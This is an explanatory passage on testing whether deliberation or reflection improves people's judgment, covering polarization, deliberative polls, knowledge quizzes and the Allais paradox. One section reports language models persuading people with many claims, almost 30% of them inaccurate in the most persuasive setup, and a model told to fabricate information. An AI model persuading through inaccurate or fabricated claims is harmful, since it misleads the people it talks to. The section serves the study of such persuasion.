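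Fading may explain some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of that survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days. People chose when to use the chatbot, so these groups may have differed in other ways, but fading would produce this pattern. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. As a result, there is no retention ratio for the open conversation's larger effect either.

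### Who comes back, and what happened in between

A follow-up includes only the people who answer it. Suppose a conversation moves 100 people by 10 points each, and the 80 who return a month later have kept 8 of those points. The retention ratio appears to be 0.8, but if the other 20 lost the whole change, the true ratio is 0.64. Lyu and colleagues lost 34 of their 160 recruits before the last survey and left them out of the analysis. In the myth experiment, 20% of the control group had dropped out after two months, compared with 11% of the chatbot group and 8% of those who read the passage.

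Hackenburg and colleagues took more precautions. They calculated the immediate and later effects from the same people, and found that participants were equally likely to return whether they had talked to a human or an AI system. AI's advantage also remained when they recalculated it under unfavourable assumptions about the people who did not return. These checks make the comparison between AI and humans fairly secure. The retention ratios are less certain, because people whose views had changed back could have been less willing to return in both groups.

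Later exposure is harder to deal with, because people go on reading, talking and using chatbots after a study ends. If members of the control group later hear the same arguments, the retention ratio falls even though nobody in the treated group has changed back. If the procedure makes people curious, they may seek out more arguments, and the ratio then includes the effect of those arguments. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave some patients a chatbot that stopped working as soon as their medical visit ended. Three to six months later, they still found an effect on the testing these patients received. A single conversation may have changed what the patients asked their doctors for, or the patients may have continued to consult other AI tools.

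Asking participants what they have read or discussed since the study would help, but comparing only those who report no later exposure can bias the result. If the conversation made people curious, the treated participants who looked nothing up are the least curious of their group and no longer resemble the control group. It is safer to vary later exposure at random, for example by sending half of each group a balanced summary of the arguments a week before the follow-up.

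## Whether people who start apart end closer together

Besides checking whether each person's answers persist over time, the company could compare people with each other. Suppose some raters begin firmly on the side of the patient who has waited longest, others begin firmly on the side of the younger patient, and the two groups are much closer together after ten minutes of reflection. This might look like evidence that reflection led them towards the right answer.

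1. The camps started with different views, so they probably had different biases and different gaps in their knowledge.
2. Different biases would be unlikely to lead both camps to the same answer.
3. After reflection, both camps moved towards the same answer.
4. So they were probably responding to something other than their biases, and the likeliest candidate is the truth.

For much the same reason, we trust two witnesses who have never met and give the same account. We would trust them less if they had both talked to the same lawyer. The argument about the raters likewise holds only if nothing except good reasons pushed both camps the same way. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. They normally made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but they chose wrongly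 36.8% of the time when everyone else in the room, all in on the experiment, agreed on a wrong line.

The amount of convergence shows how much weight people gave to the material they shared, but not whether the material deserved it. Suppose people rate their support for the younger patient from 0 to 100, and the two camps start at 20 and 80. Everyone reads a briefing that argues for a rating of 70, and moves halfway from their own view towards it. The camps end at 45 and 75, so the gap falls from 60 points to 30 and average support rises from 50 to 60. If the full evidence supports 70, the average has moved towards the better answer. If the evidence supports 30 and the briefing was slanted, the same shift has moved the average away from the better answer. Had the briefing argued for 10 instead, the camps would have ended at 15 and 45, again 30 points apart.

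The company can make a shared slant less likely by having several teams write briefings independently and giving each camp a different one. It also needs a control group, because camps chosen for their extreme first answers will move closer together through regression to the mean.

### Agreement on something more extreme

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they usually end up closer together and further in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists call this group polarization, and Sunstein (2000) uses it in *Deliberative Trouble?* to question the value of deliberation. Suppose three raters at 60, 65 and 70 discuss the kidney question and end at 78, 80 and 82, while three others at 30, 35 and 40 end at 18, 20 and 22. The range within each group shrinks from 10 points to 4, so a researcher who studied only one group would report convergence, even though the gap between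 the group averages doubles from 30 to 60.

In one experiment that Sunstein reviews, moderately feminist women became more strongly feminist after discussion. In another, white participants inclined to racial prejudice became less willing to blame white racism for the conditions African Americans faced in cities, while those who weren't inclined to prejudice became more willing. Discussion also made 12 of 13 groups of management students more willing to take risks. But groups become more cautious on some questions, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain.

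One cause is that members of a group that favours the younger patient will know more arguments for that side, and each will hear some that are new to her. The other cause is comparison with others. People like to see themselves, and to be seen, as holding the kind of position the group admires. A woman who thinks she is unusually concerned with saving years of life may find that she is only average in this group, and take a more extreme position. In the experiments on risk, learning other people's positions without discussion produced a shift about half as large as discussion did.

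Sunstein questions whether discussion improves judgment if it moves groups further in whichever direction they already leaned. The two groups of white participants moved in opposite directions on the same question, so they can't both have moved towards the truth. He accepts that it is reasonable for a person to follow the arguments she hears, but those arguments depend on who else is in her group.

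Sunstein therefore recommends mixed groups, but doesn't think they solve everything. Their members tend to give the least weight to people of low status, who may need to talk among themselves before they can develop their views. A mixed group may thus converge because its quieter members have given way. The organisers must also decide which views to include, which seems to require already knowing which view is right. Sunstein replies that people can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing that.

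### A weekend with both sides

Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll weakens both causes of group polarization. Balanced briefings, trained moderators and opposing experts make the arguments participants hear more balanced. Participants never vote or raise their hands, and give their final answers in confidential questionnaires, so they have less reason to match the group. Sunstein agrees that these polls don't systematically polarize people. In one of his examples, support for making divorce harder to get rose from 36% to 57%, whereas group polarization would have strengthened the opposing majority.

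Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, argues that deliberation can both reduce polarization and deepen public judgment. America in One Room provides good evidence for the claim about polarization. Before deliberating, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans chose opposite ends of a 0-to-10 scale on each of its 26 most polarized proposals, and most members of each party who took a side leaned toward their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The change was statistically significant on 19, including one where Republicans crossed to the Democrats' side.

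People who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals, and significantly more so than the control group. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain the whole change. On the 21 less polarised proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on only five. Fishkin and colleagues had expected a larger effect on the polarised proposals because they thought many partisans had formed those views without seriously considering the other side's arguments.

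The table gives each party's average support before and after the weekend for five of the 26 proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who came illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
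| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

On every proposal here except health care, both parties clearly moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because one of them moved further. If they had been compromising, Democrats would have become more willing to admit fewer refugees, and they didn't. Something moved both parties, as in the example of the two camps and the briefing. It may have been a good argument, since Democrats who turned against the bond and other expensive proposals mentioned the national debt, for example. Or it may have been a slant in the material or the discussion. A general political slant seems unlikely, because participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, and experts with opposing views had checked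 the briefings. But neither fact rules out a lopsided discussion of a single proposal.

Participants also came to like each other more. Democrats' rating of Republicans rose by 13 points on a thermometer scale of warmth, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose by 14, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. A confidential questionnaire removes the pressure to agree in public, but people may still move towards the views of those they have come to like.

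### Who moved past whom

Very different changes of opinion can produce the same final spread. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 9 out of 10. If their ratings move to 4, 5 and 7, they have drawn together and kept their order. If they move to 7, 4 and 5, the person who gave the lowest rating now gives the highest. Both outcomes contain the same three scores, so they have the same variance, a standard measure of disagreement.

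Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, used a measure called Kendall's τ to tell such changes apart. It compares every pair of people before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs.

When the three people keep their order, τ is 1. When they move to 7, 4 and 5, two of the three pairs reverse, so τ is −1/3. Goyal and colleagues think convergence with the order intact is consistent with conformity or regression to the mean, while reordering suggests that people reconsidered the question.

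They also measured the change in variance and what they call mean reversion, the tendency for high first answers to fall and low ones to rise. Mean reversion is the correlation between the first answer and the later change, with its sign reversed. It would be about 0.71 even if everyone answered at random both times, so it means little without a control group.

They applied these measures to two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll had 71 questions about safety in virtual worlds and 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll had 44 questions about generative AI and 1,529 participants in four countries. The control groups answered the questions twice without deliberating. The first three rows of the table give the median across questions.

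| Measure | 2022 participants | 2022 control | 2023 participants | 2023 control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

The control groups' results count against using convergence as a test of improved judgment. Disagreement fell on almost every question among people who had read and discussed nothing for the study, and in 2022 the typical fall was larger for them than for the participants. Deliberation made the results less uniform, with participants moving closer together on some questions and further apart on others.

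Deliberation also reordered people on nearly every question, but only slightly. The share of pairs that swap order is (1 − τ) ÷ 2. In 2022 this was about 38% for participants and 35% for the control group, and in 2023 it was about 34% and 31%. Most of the reordering would therefore have happened without deliberation. The rest may reflect real reconsideration, but careless answers also reorder people. A low τ is good evidence against a uniform drift towards the middle, but it can't show that people had good reasons for changing their answers.

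Goyal and colleagues used a third poll, from 2021, to study what moved people. In it, 617 participants at American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms. A language model rated 6,232 statements for how much they supported the proposal (0 to 2), how well they justified their point and how new their ideas were (both 1 to 5). For each extra point of average support voiced in a group, the group's opinion shifted about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point of justification strengthened this relationship by about 0.47. New ideas made no detectable difference. The pattern also held for people who said nothing about a proposal, which suggests that listening was enough to shift their opinions.

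Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that participants selectively took up well-reasoned arguments. However, the language model scored justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, so a moving but atypical story could score highly. The poll also had no control group, and some people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already convinced them. The results also fit Sunstein's account, because even at an event with balanced materials, how far a group moved was related to what its members happened to say.

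### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

People can come to understand a question in the same way, agreeing on the dimension along which the options differ, while still giving different answers. Political theorists call this meta-agreement. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a choice between coal, gas and wind power. Coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between on both counts. Suppose a town splits into three equal groups, which rank the options as follows.

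| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | coal, gas, wind | coal, gas, wind |
| **Group 2** | gas, wind, coal | gas, wind, coal |
| **Group 3** | wind, coal, gas | wind, gas, coal |

Before the discussion, two-thirds of the town prefer coal to gas, two-thirds prefer gas to wind, and two-thirds prefer wind to coal. Each option therefore loses to one of the others, and the winner depends on which pair is voted on first. During the discussion, the people in group 3 learn that gas is cleaner than coal and move it up to second place. Gas now beats both of the others by two to one, although the town is still as divided about its first choice.

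The rankings after the discussion are single-peaked. This means that the options can stand in one line, here coal, gas, wind, so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. List and colleagues measured how close a group comes to this with

S = largest number of people whose rankings fit a single line ÷ all people.

In the town, S rises from 2/3 to 1. The researchers then calculated S before and after nine deliberative polls, which covered 13 issues in Texas, Connecticut, Britain and Australia. It rose by 0.101 on average, and by 0.141 on issues that had received little public attention, such as the sources of electricity for Texas. It did not change overall on three prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when residents of greater New Haven discussed how far their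 towns should share tax revenue.

Agreement on the first choice rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. In one Texas poll, S rose from 0.374 to 0.496 while the share of people who ranked conserving energy first fell from 72% to 35%. A company that measured only agreement on the answer would have counted that poll as a failure.

The New Haven poll is some evidence that the discussions caused the rise. Half the participants discussed tax revenue first and the other half started with the local airport. In each half, S on tax revenue rose largely or entirely while that half was discussing it. People might still have copied the rankings of politicians they trust, which would raise S without much thought. List and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation because S rose by 0.147 among people who knew more by the end and by only 0.052 among those who knew less.

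Whether meta-agreement is an improvement depends on what people had to stop considering to reach it. In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) object that meta-agreement is much more demanding than it looks and leaves little room for pluralism, because everyone has to judge the options on the same dimension and place them in the same order along it. A woman in group 3 might have ranked gas last because she feared depending on imports. If the discussion taught her to think only about cost and cleanliness, S would rise because she had dropped a good reason. A briefing that presented the choice purely as cost against cleanliness could have the same effect.

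### Disagreement that better judgment can create

Correcting a mistake can even drive people apart. Suppose two patients need a kidney. The older one has waited five years longer, but Ana and Ben both believe the younger one would gain 20 more years of life from the transplant. Ana counts a year of waiting as heavily as three years of life, so she treats the longer wait as worth 15 years of life. Ben counts them equally, so he treats it as worth 5. Both therefore prefer the younger patient. They then learn that the younger patient would gain only 10 more years. Ben still prefers the younger patient, but Ana now prefers the older one. They now disagree because each is applying their own values to the right number. Some of the 28 questions on which disagreement rose in the 2022 poll may be like this, though we can't tell which from variance alone.

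Improved judgment should bring people's views closer together to the extent that they disagreed because of factual mistakes. Where they weigh the same considerations differently, there is no general reason to expect their views to converge. Some philosophers would say that Ana, Ben or both must have the wrong weights, but even then, both have dropped a false belief. Two people with the same facts may also end up disagreeing because they heard the arguments in a different order, and such a disagreement deserves less respect than one between settled values.

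To separate these cases, the company could ask people to estimate how many years each patient would gain and to say how many years of life they think a year of waiting is worth. If the estimates converge on the correct figure and the remaining disagreement matches how people weigh waiting time, they probably understood the choice and valued different things. If people give the same estimates and weights but still disagree about who should get the kidney, noise or some unmeasured consideration is a more likely explanation.

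### When discussion spreads the wrong answer

Disagreement can also be useful during a discussion, because it gives people a reason to share what they know. In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) analyse a mathematical model of jurors who choose between two options. The better option is the one supported by more pieces of evidence. The jury proceeds as follows.

1. Each juror draws the same number of pieces of evidence at random.
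2. Each juror votes for the option that more of her own pieces support.
3. Jurors who disagree with the majority show everyone all their evidence for their own side. Jurors in the majority see nothing to correct and keep theirs to themselves.
4. Everyone takes the new evidence into account and votes again. The discussion ends when nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to show.

In the smallest example, five pieces of evidence support the better option and four support the worse one. Three jurors draw three pieces each. Two of them hold two pieces for the better option and one for the worse, so the better option leads by two votes to one. The third juror then shows the others her two pieces for the worse option. Each of them now has three pieces for the worse option and two for the better, so they change sides. The discussion stops because all three jurors now agree on the worse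 option.

Bauer and Haret prove when this happens in very large juries. Suppose 60 pieces of evidence support the better option and 40 the worse one, and each juror draws an odd number of pieces, which rules out ties in the first vote. A vote without discussion almost certainly gives the right answer. If jurors start with fewer than 40 pieces each, discussion then almost certainly makes them unanimously wrong, because the dissenters together show all 40 pieces for the worse option and no juror has enough evidence for the better one to outweigh them. If jurors start with between 40 and 65 pieces, the majority still switches to the worse option, but a few jurors hold out. These holdouts are now the dissenters, so they show all 60 pieces for the better option, and a second round corrects the mistake. With about 69 pieces or more, the majority is right throughout.

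So discussion in the model is safe only if jurors are well informed before it starts, and for many juries it must also continue after the first change of mind. Bauer and Haret think the range in which discussion does harm may be the more realistic one. In simulations with poorly informed jurors, the group did better when evidence for the better option was somewhat harder to find. Supporters of that option then started in the minority, which gave them a reason to speak up.

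The model leaves out that real people can reject evidence, give some of it more weight, or hide it for strategic reasons. It does show that complete agreement among jurors who share evidence honestly can be just as firm when they are wrong as when they are right. It also suggests remedying this by having the majority show its evidence too. In a large jury, everyone would then see all 100 pieces and choose the better option. Balanced briefing materials do something similar, provided that their writers have found the arguments that matter on each side.

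## Whether people changed because they learned something

To check whether the briefing informed its raters, the company could quiz them on kidney transplants before and after the ten minutes. It could then see whether the raters who learned most also changed their answers most.

If reflection improves judgment by informing people, those who learn more should change their opinions more, and they should move towards the opinions that well-informed people already hold. Fatigue, politeness or a pushy speaker could also change opinions, but there is no obvious reason those changes would follow either pattern.

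Checking the direction of a change requires an estimate of what people would think if they knew more. Political scientists often get one from surveys that include a knowledge quiz, by comparing people who are alike in age, sex, income and so on but have different scores. If 60% of well-informed retired women support a policy and only 40% of poorly informed ones do, they would predict that informing the second group would raise its support to 60%. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and Collective Preferences*, compared estimates of this kind with the results of deliberative polling on the same people. Political awareness had a strong effect on individuals' preferences by both methods. Predictions from surveys assume that the well-informed and poorly informed groups differ only in what they know, but people who follow politics closely may also want different things from it.

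### A quiz about British prisons

The first deliberative poll brought 301 people to Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime for a weekend. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports how they did before and after on true-or-false statements about the law and British politics. The table leaves out one trick question that the researchers dropped from their analysis.

| Statement | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
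|---|---|---|
| Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe (true) | 50 | 80 |
| Britain has more life-sentence prisoners than all the other European Community countries combined (true) | 20 | 58 |
| A local magistrates' court can hold a jury trial (false) | 58 | 68 |
| British courts can sentence a murderer to death (false) | 85 | 80 |
| Parliament has about 100 members (false) | 69 | 67 |
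| General elections can be at most four years apart (false) | 27 | 25 |
| Britain elects Parliament by proportional representation (false) | 55 | 55 |

Opinions moved too. On a scale from 0 to 100, average support for stricter punishment fell from 60 to 54. To find out who had moved, Luskin and his co-authors grouped most of the policy questions into five scores and estimated, for each score,

change in opinion = a + b × (share of the quiz correct at the end) + c × (own first opinion − small group's average first opinion).

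Here b measures the link between knowledge and change in views, and c is meant to capture any pull towards the views of the person's discussion group. On punishment, police powers, suspects' rights and self-protection, people who got all seven answers right moved about 7 to 10 points further in the overall direction of change than people who got none right. Knowledge had practically no link with changes in views on the social causes of crime, such as lax discipline in schools, although support for tackling them rose by 5 points.

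The link is real but modest. The average quiz score rose by about 10 percentage points over the weekend. At the estimated rate, that rise goes with less than 1 point of the 6-point fall in support for stricter punishment. Luskin and colleagues would say, plausibly, that the seven questions stand in for everything else people learned about crime. But the score also seems to measure how attentive or well informed people were in general. Three of the seven questions were about general politics, on which participants learned nothing that weekend. None was about policing or home security, yet high scorers' views moved further on both.

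The researchers also used the final score instead of the gain, because someone who starts with seven right answers can't improve their score, even though well-informed people usually learn the most from new material. But the final score gives a woman who arrived knowing the size of the prison population the same credit as someone who learned it in Manchester, even though that fact can't be the reason for any later change in her views on prisons.

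### A poll in which learning explained nothing

In *How deliberation makes better citizens*, Hansen and Normann Andersen (2007) report that knowledge and opinions also changed when 364 Danes met to discuss joining the euro. But average knowledge and average opinion can both change even if the people who learned something are not the ones who changed their minds, so the test has to compare individuals.

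Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, measured changes in knowledge and opinion among 348 people from across the European Union who spent three days near Brussels in 2009 discussing immigration and climate change. Their scores on a six-point quiz rose significantly between April and August, while those of a control group of 729 barely changed. Their support for immigration also rose, from 5.47 to 5.79 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the control group's went from 5.08 to 5.10.

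Yet Sanders found no statistically significant link between how much participants learned and how much they changed on any of eight attitudes, including how serious a problem they thought climate change was and how European they felt. When Sanders used the final knowledge score instead of the gain, as in the British study, one of the eight links was significant, but it was negative, with people who knew more coming to rate immigration as a less important problem. Sanders also tested whether learning mattered more for some people than for others, such as those whose groups had better discussions. Only 4 of these 56 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about three.

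The timing may explain part of the contrast with Manchester. Luskin and his co-authors measured opinions as the weekend ended, whereas Sanders used answers from August, when people had had more than two months to forget. Another possible explanation is that knowledge can reinforce the opinions people already hold, as the political scientist John Zaller found. If facts about immigration made its supporters more favourable and its opponents less so, the two effects would cancel out in a study that measured only movement in one direction.

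Sanders suggests that the academics who run these events tend to be liberal, and that their outlook may influence participants even when the organisers try to be neutral. He points out that participants also grew fonder of the European Union, which wasn't on the agenda. To test this, he proposes running events that differ only in the organisers' style and outlook.

### Reading before talking

It also helps to know when people change their minds. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury (a small panel that hears evidence on a public question) considering an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, when they did much of their thinking privately, than during the formal discussion that followed.

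This fits the idea that information changes minds, and it suggests that the company might get much of the benefit of a discussion by briefing people and giving them time to think alone. But the information phase came first, so it may have changed everyone who was easy to change. A juror could also have settled her view because she had time to consider the question, without learning anything new.

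Measuring knowledge at several points would help separate these possibilities. *Knowledge Gain and Attitude Change During a Deliberative Poll* (Herman and Ignácz, 2022) quotes Hansen's analysis of the Danish poll, in which about a third of participants learned both before and during the event, and slightly less than a third learned at each stage alone. If learning changes opinions, people who learned only from the reading should have changed their minds mostly before they arrived, and people who learned only at the event should have changed them there. That pattern would be harder to explain by some people being more attentive in general, though people may still pay attention at one stage and not the other.

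### Why learning and changing can go together by accident

Attentive people tend to learn more, and they may also be more willing to reconsider. In a hypothetical study, 80 of 100 attentive raters learn a fact and 50 change their answer, while 20 of 100 inattentive raters learn it and 10 change theirs. Within each group, raters who learn the fact are just as likely to change their answer as those who don't. Across both groups, 42 of the 100 raters who learn the fact change their answer (40 attentive and 2 inattentive), compared with 18 of the 100 who don't, even though learning it has no effect.

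A short quiz can also fail to show a real link between learning and changed preferences. Herman and Ignácz studied a poll on unemployment in the Kaposvár region of Hungary, where 108 people answered nine multiple-choice questions on three occasions. Each question had four possible answers and a "don't know" option. Someone who guessed at all nine questions on two occasions would have about a one-in-five chance of scoring at least two points higher the second time. The right answers included several percentages and the names of two local settlements. A participant could forget all of these and still have learned something that mattered, such as why a neighbour had been out of work for years.

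A link between learning and opinion can also reflect which facts the organisers chose to teach and test. The two facts that people in Manchester learned best were that Britain locked up more people than its neighbours and gave out more life sentences. Both fit better with the case for sending fewer people to prison. If the quiz had asked how many burglars offend again after a community sentence, the people who learned most might have moved towards favouring harsher punishment.

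### Assigning the facts at random

The company can deal with differences in attentiveness by letting chance decide who learns what.

1. It asks advocates for each patient to supply ten relevant facts, and checks that all twenty are true.
2. It shows each rater ten of the twenty, chosen at random, and explains that a computer picked them.
3. Everyone answers the kidney question and then takes a quiz on all twenty facts.
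4. For each fact, the company compares the raters who saw it with those who didn't.

Because chance decides who sees a fact, attentive people should be equally common in both groups. The effect of learning the fact is then

effect of learning = difference in average support ÷ difference in the share of people who know the fact.

Suppose that among raters who saw a fact, average support for the younger patient is 55 and 70% answer the quiz question about the fact correctly, while among raters who didn't see it, average support is 50 and 20% answer correctly. Showing the fact taught it to an extra 50% of raters and raised average support by 5 points, so learning it raised those raters' support by about 10 points. The foreign aid experiment by Jordan and colleagues was a simpler version with one fact, the small share of the American budget that goes to aid.

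The calculation assumes that seeing a fact changes opinions only by teaching it. That would be wrong if raters took the fact as a hint about the answer the company wanted, so the company should tell them about the computer. It should also give one extra group all twenty facts, because two facts together can have an effect that neither has alone. The design can show which facts change people's answers, but not that these are the right twenty facts or that people give them the right weight.

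### More information, less of it true

Information can also change minds when much of it is wrong. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models, each told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. They then used language models to count the factual claims in the conversations and rate their accuracy. In the samples they checked, the results closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

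The more claims a model made, the more it persuaded people. Across the different instructions the researchers gave the models, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of opinion change. Across all the conditions they tested, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations, such as a confident tone, may have caused some of the opinion change.

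When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. At those rates, a conversation with 25 claims would contain about 9 or 10 inaccurate ones, and a conversation with 10 claims about 2. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

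For a given total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that including more false ones made a model more persuasive. But it is unclear whether false claims are less persuasive than true ones. The model they told to fabricate information was not significantly more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, which is too little for a good test. If people can't tell true claims from false ones during a nine-minute conversation, the amount of information they took in is poor evidence that their judgment improved. The 36–42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect that remained a month later could come from people remembering its false claims as well as its true ones.

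If a company wrote its quiz from such a chatbot's claims, raters would get credit for believing the chatbot's mistakes. The company should write the questions independently and include facts that favour the other side. Otherwise, a chatbot could palter, misleading people with true but carefully selected statements, and still raise their scores.

### Right answers that don't carry over

People can also reach a true belief without learning how to judge the next case. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 people over four weeks to decide whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. In each of three sessions, participants judged some items and discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds. The chatbot looked up evidence on the web, tried to change their minds if they were wrong and supported them if they were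 right. Participants then judged new items without help.

Participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21% when they had the chatbot's help. But their accuracy on new items they judged alone afterwards was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mostly because they had trouble spotting fakes. The researchers had kept only news items that their system classified correctly, so participants could have improved their assisted scores just by agreeing with it. The assisted gain is therefore no evidence that they understood why an item was fake.

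Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may erode people's ability to detect misinformation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that participants learned no lasting skill. In each session, participants also judged items alone before talking to the chatbot, and those scores did not change significantly over the month. They should have fallen too if participants had lost the skill. The decline in scores measured after the chatbot conversation may be a short-lived effect of relying on the chatbot a few minutes earlier, or of boredom by the third session. A comparison group that judged the same items without a chatbot would help show whether boredom was the cause.

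The company could borrow the idea of testing people on new cases. After the kidney briefing, it could describe two patients who need a liver and ask raters which facts they would want before choosing. Someone who understood why the expected gain in years matters should ask about it, whereas someone who only went along with the briefing might not.

### When the same fact should move people differently

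On questions of value, people who learn the same fact needn't all change their answers. When Ana and Ben learned that the younger patient would gain 10 more years of life, not 20, only Ana switched to the older patient, because she gave more weight to that patient's five extra years of waiting. Ben learned just as much, and he was right, by his own values, to keep his answer.

The company can use this to make a sharper prediction. Suppose a person thinks a year of waiting is worth w years of life, so the five-year difference in waiting is worth 5w. Before the correction, they should favour the older patient if 5w is more than 20, and afterwards if it is more than 10. The new figure should change the answers only of people whose w is between 2 and 4. If the company asks for w before the briefing and finds that 60% of the people in that range switch but only 5% of the others do, people are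 probably applying their existing values to the new fact. If 30% switch regardless of their w, they may be taking the correction as a hint about how to answer.

This version of the test doesn't require everyone to move towards the opinions of the well informed, who may have different values. It would also detect the opposing changes that might have cancelled out in Brussels. But it treats w as fixed, and a briefing may change w too. Some changes in w rest on facts. A rater who learns what years of dialysis do to a patient may decide that waiting is worse than she thought, and the company can test her knowledge of dialysis. Or she may already know this and raise w because someone convinces her that a place in the queue is a kind of promise. Her quiz score would then stay the same, because she has learned no new fact about the patients.

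## Whether the new judgment withstands counter-arguments

The company can't learn much about that last rater from a quiz, because she was moved by an argument rather than a fact. It could instead show her the best case for the younger patient, ask the question again and see whether she keeps her new answer. That case should not move her much if she had already weighed it, but it may well change her mind if she had heard only about queues and promises. Researchers have run experiments of this kind since the 1960s, many of them on a puzzle about gambles with a precise argument on each side.

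### Savage corrects himself

The puzzle dates from a conference in Paris in May 1952. The American statistician Leonard Savage was there to present a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two imaginary choices:

- **Situation 1:** $500,000 for certain (Gamble 1), or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (Gamble 2).
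- **Situation 2:** an 11% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3), or a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (Gamble 4).

Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. In the first situation, a chance at a bigger fortune doesn't seem worth even a small risk of losing a certain one. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the bigger prize looks better.

Together these choices contradict Savage's theory, in which a rational person picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Let u be the value he places on a prize, with u($0) = 0. Preferring Gamble 1 means that u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000), so 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 means that 0.11 × u($500,000) is less than 0.10 × u($2,500,000).

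The disputed part of the theory rests on what Savage called the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. The businessman should therefore buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. Similarly, if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. To apply this to Allais's gambles, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets.

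| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 2** | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 3** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| **Gamble 4** | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each situation, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage picks. On the other eleven tickets, the two situations are identical. Savage decided he would rather have the sure $500,000 on those eleven tickets, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

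It is harder to say what the error was. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct Savage's thinking step by step and find no mistake in how he formed the first preference. Allais had told him every prize and probability, and nothing suggests that he misread them or acted against his better judgment. Only the layout changed. Allais's wording leads a reader to compare an 89% chance of winning nothing with a 90% chance, and the difference seems trivial. The table leads a reader to compare no chance of losing $500,000 with one ticket's chance of losing it, which seems a more serious difference. Savage formed an immediate preference from each layout, then used the sure-thing principle to extend the one from the table to the whole gamble. This left him with two contradictory preferences. According to Dietrich and colleagues, the first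 faded because he approved of the table, which sets out choices the way his own theory does.

Savage's other example has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, because the extra cost looks small beside the price of the car. He then reflects that he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Savage calls the temptation an error but doesn't explain why the second comparison is the right one. Someone who trusted Allais's layout of the gambles more than Savage's table could follow all of Savage's steps and then discard the preference Savage kept. His reasoning therefore shows how a person can come to satisfy a principle of rationality, but not that people who break the principle are mistaken by their own standards.

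### Arguing against whatever people chose

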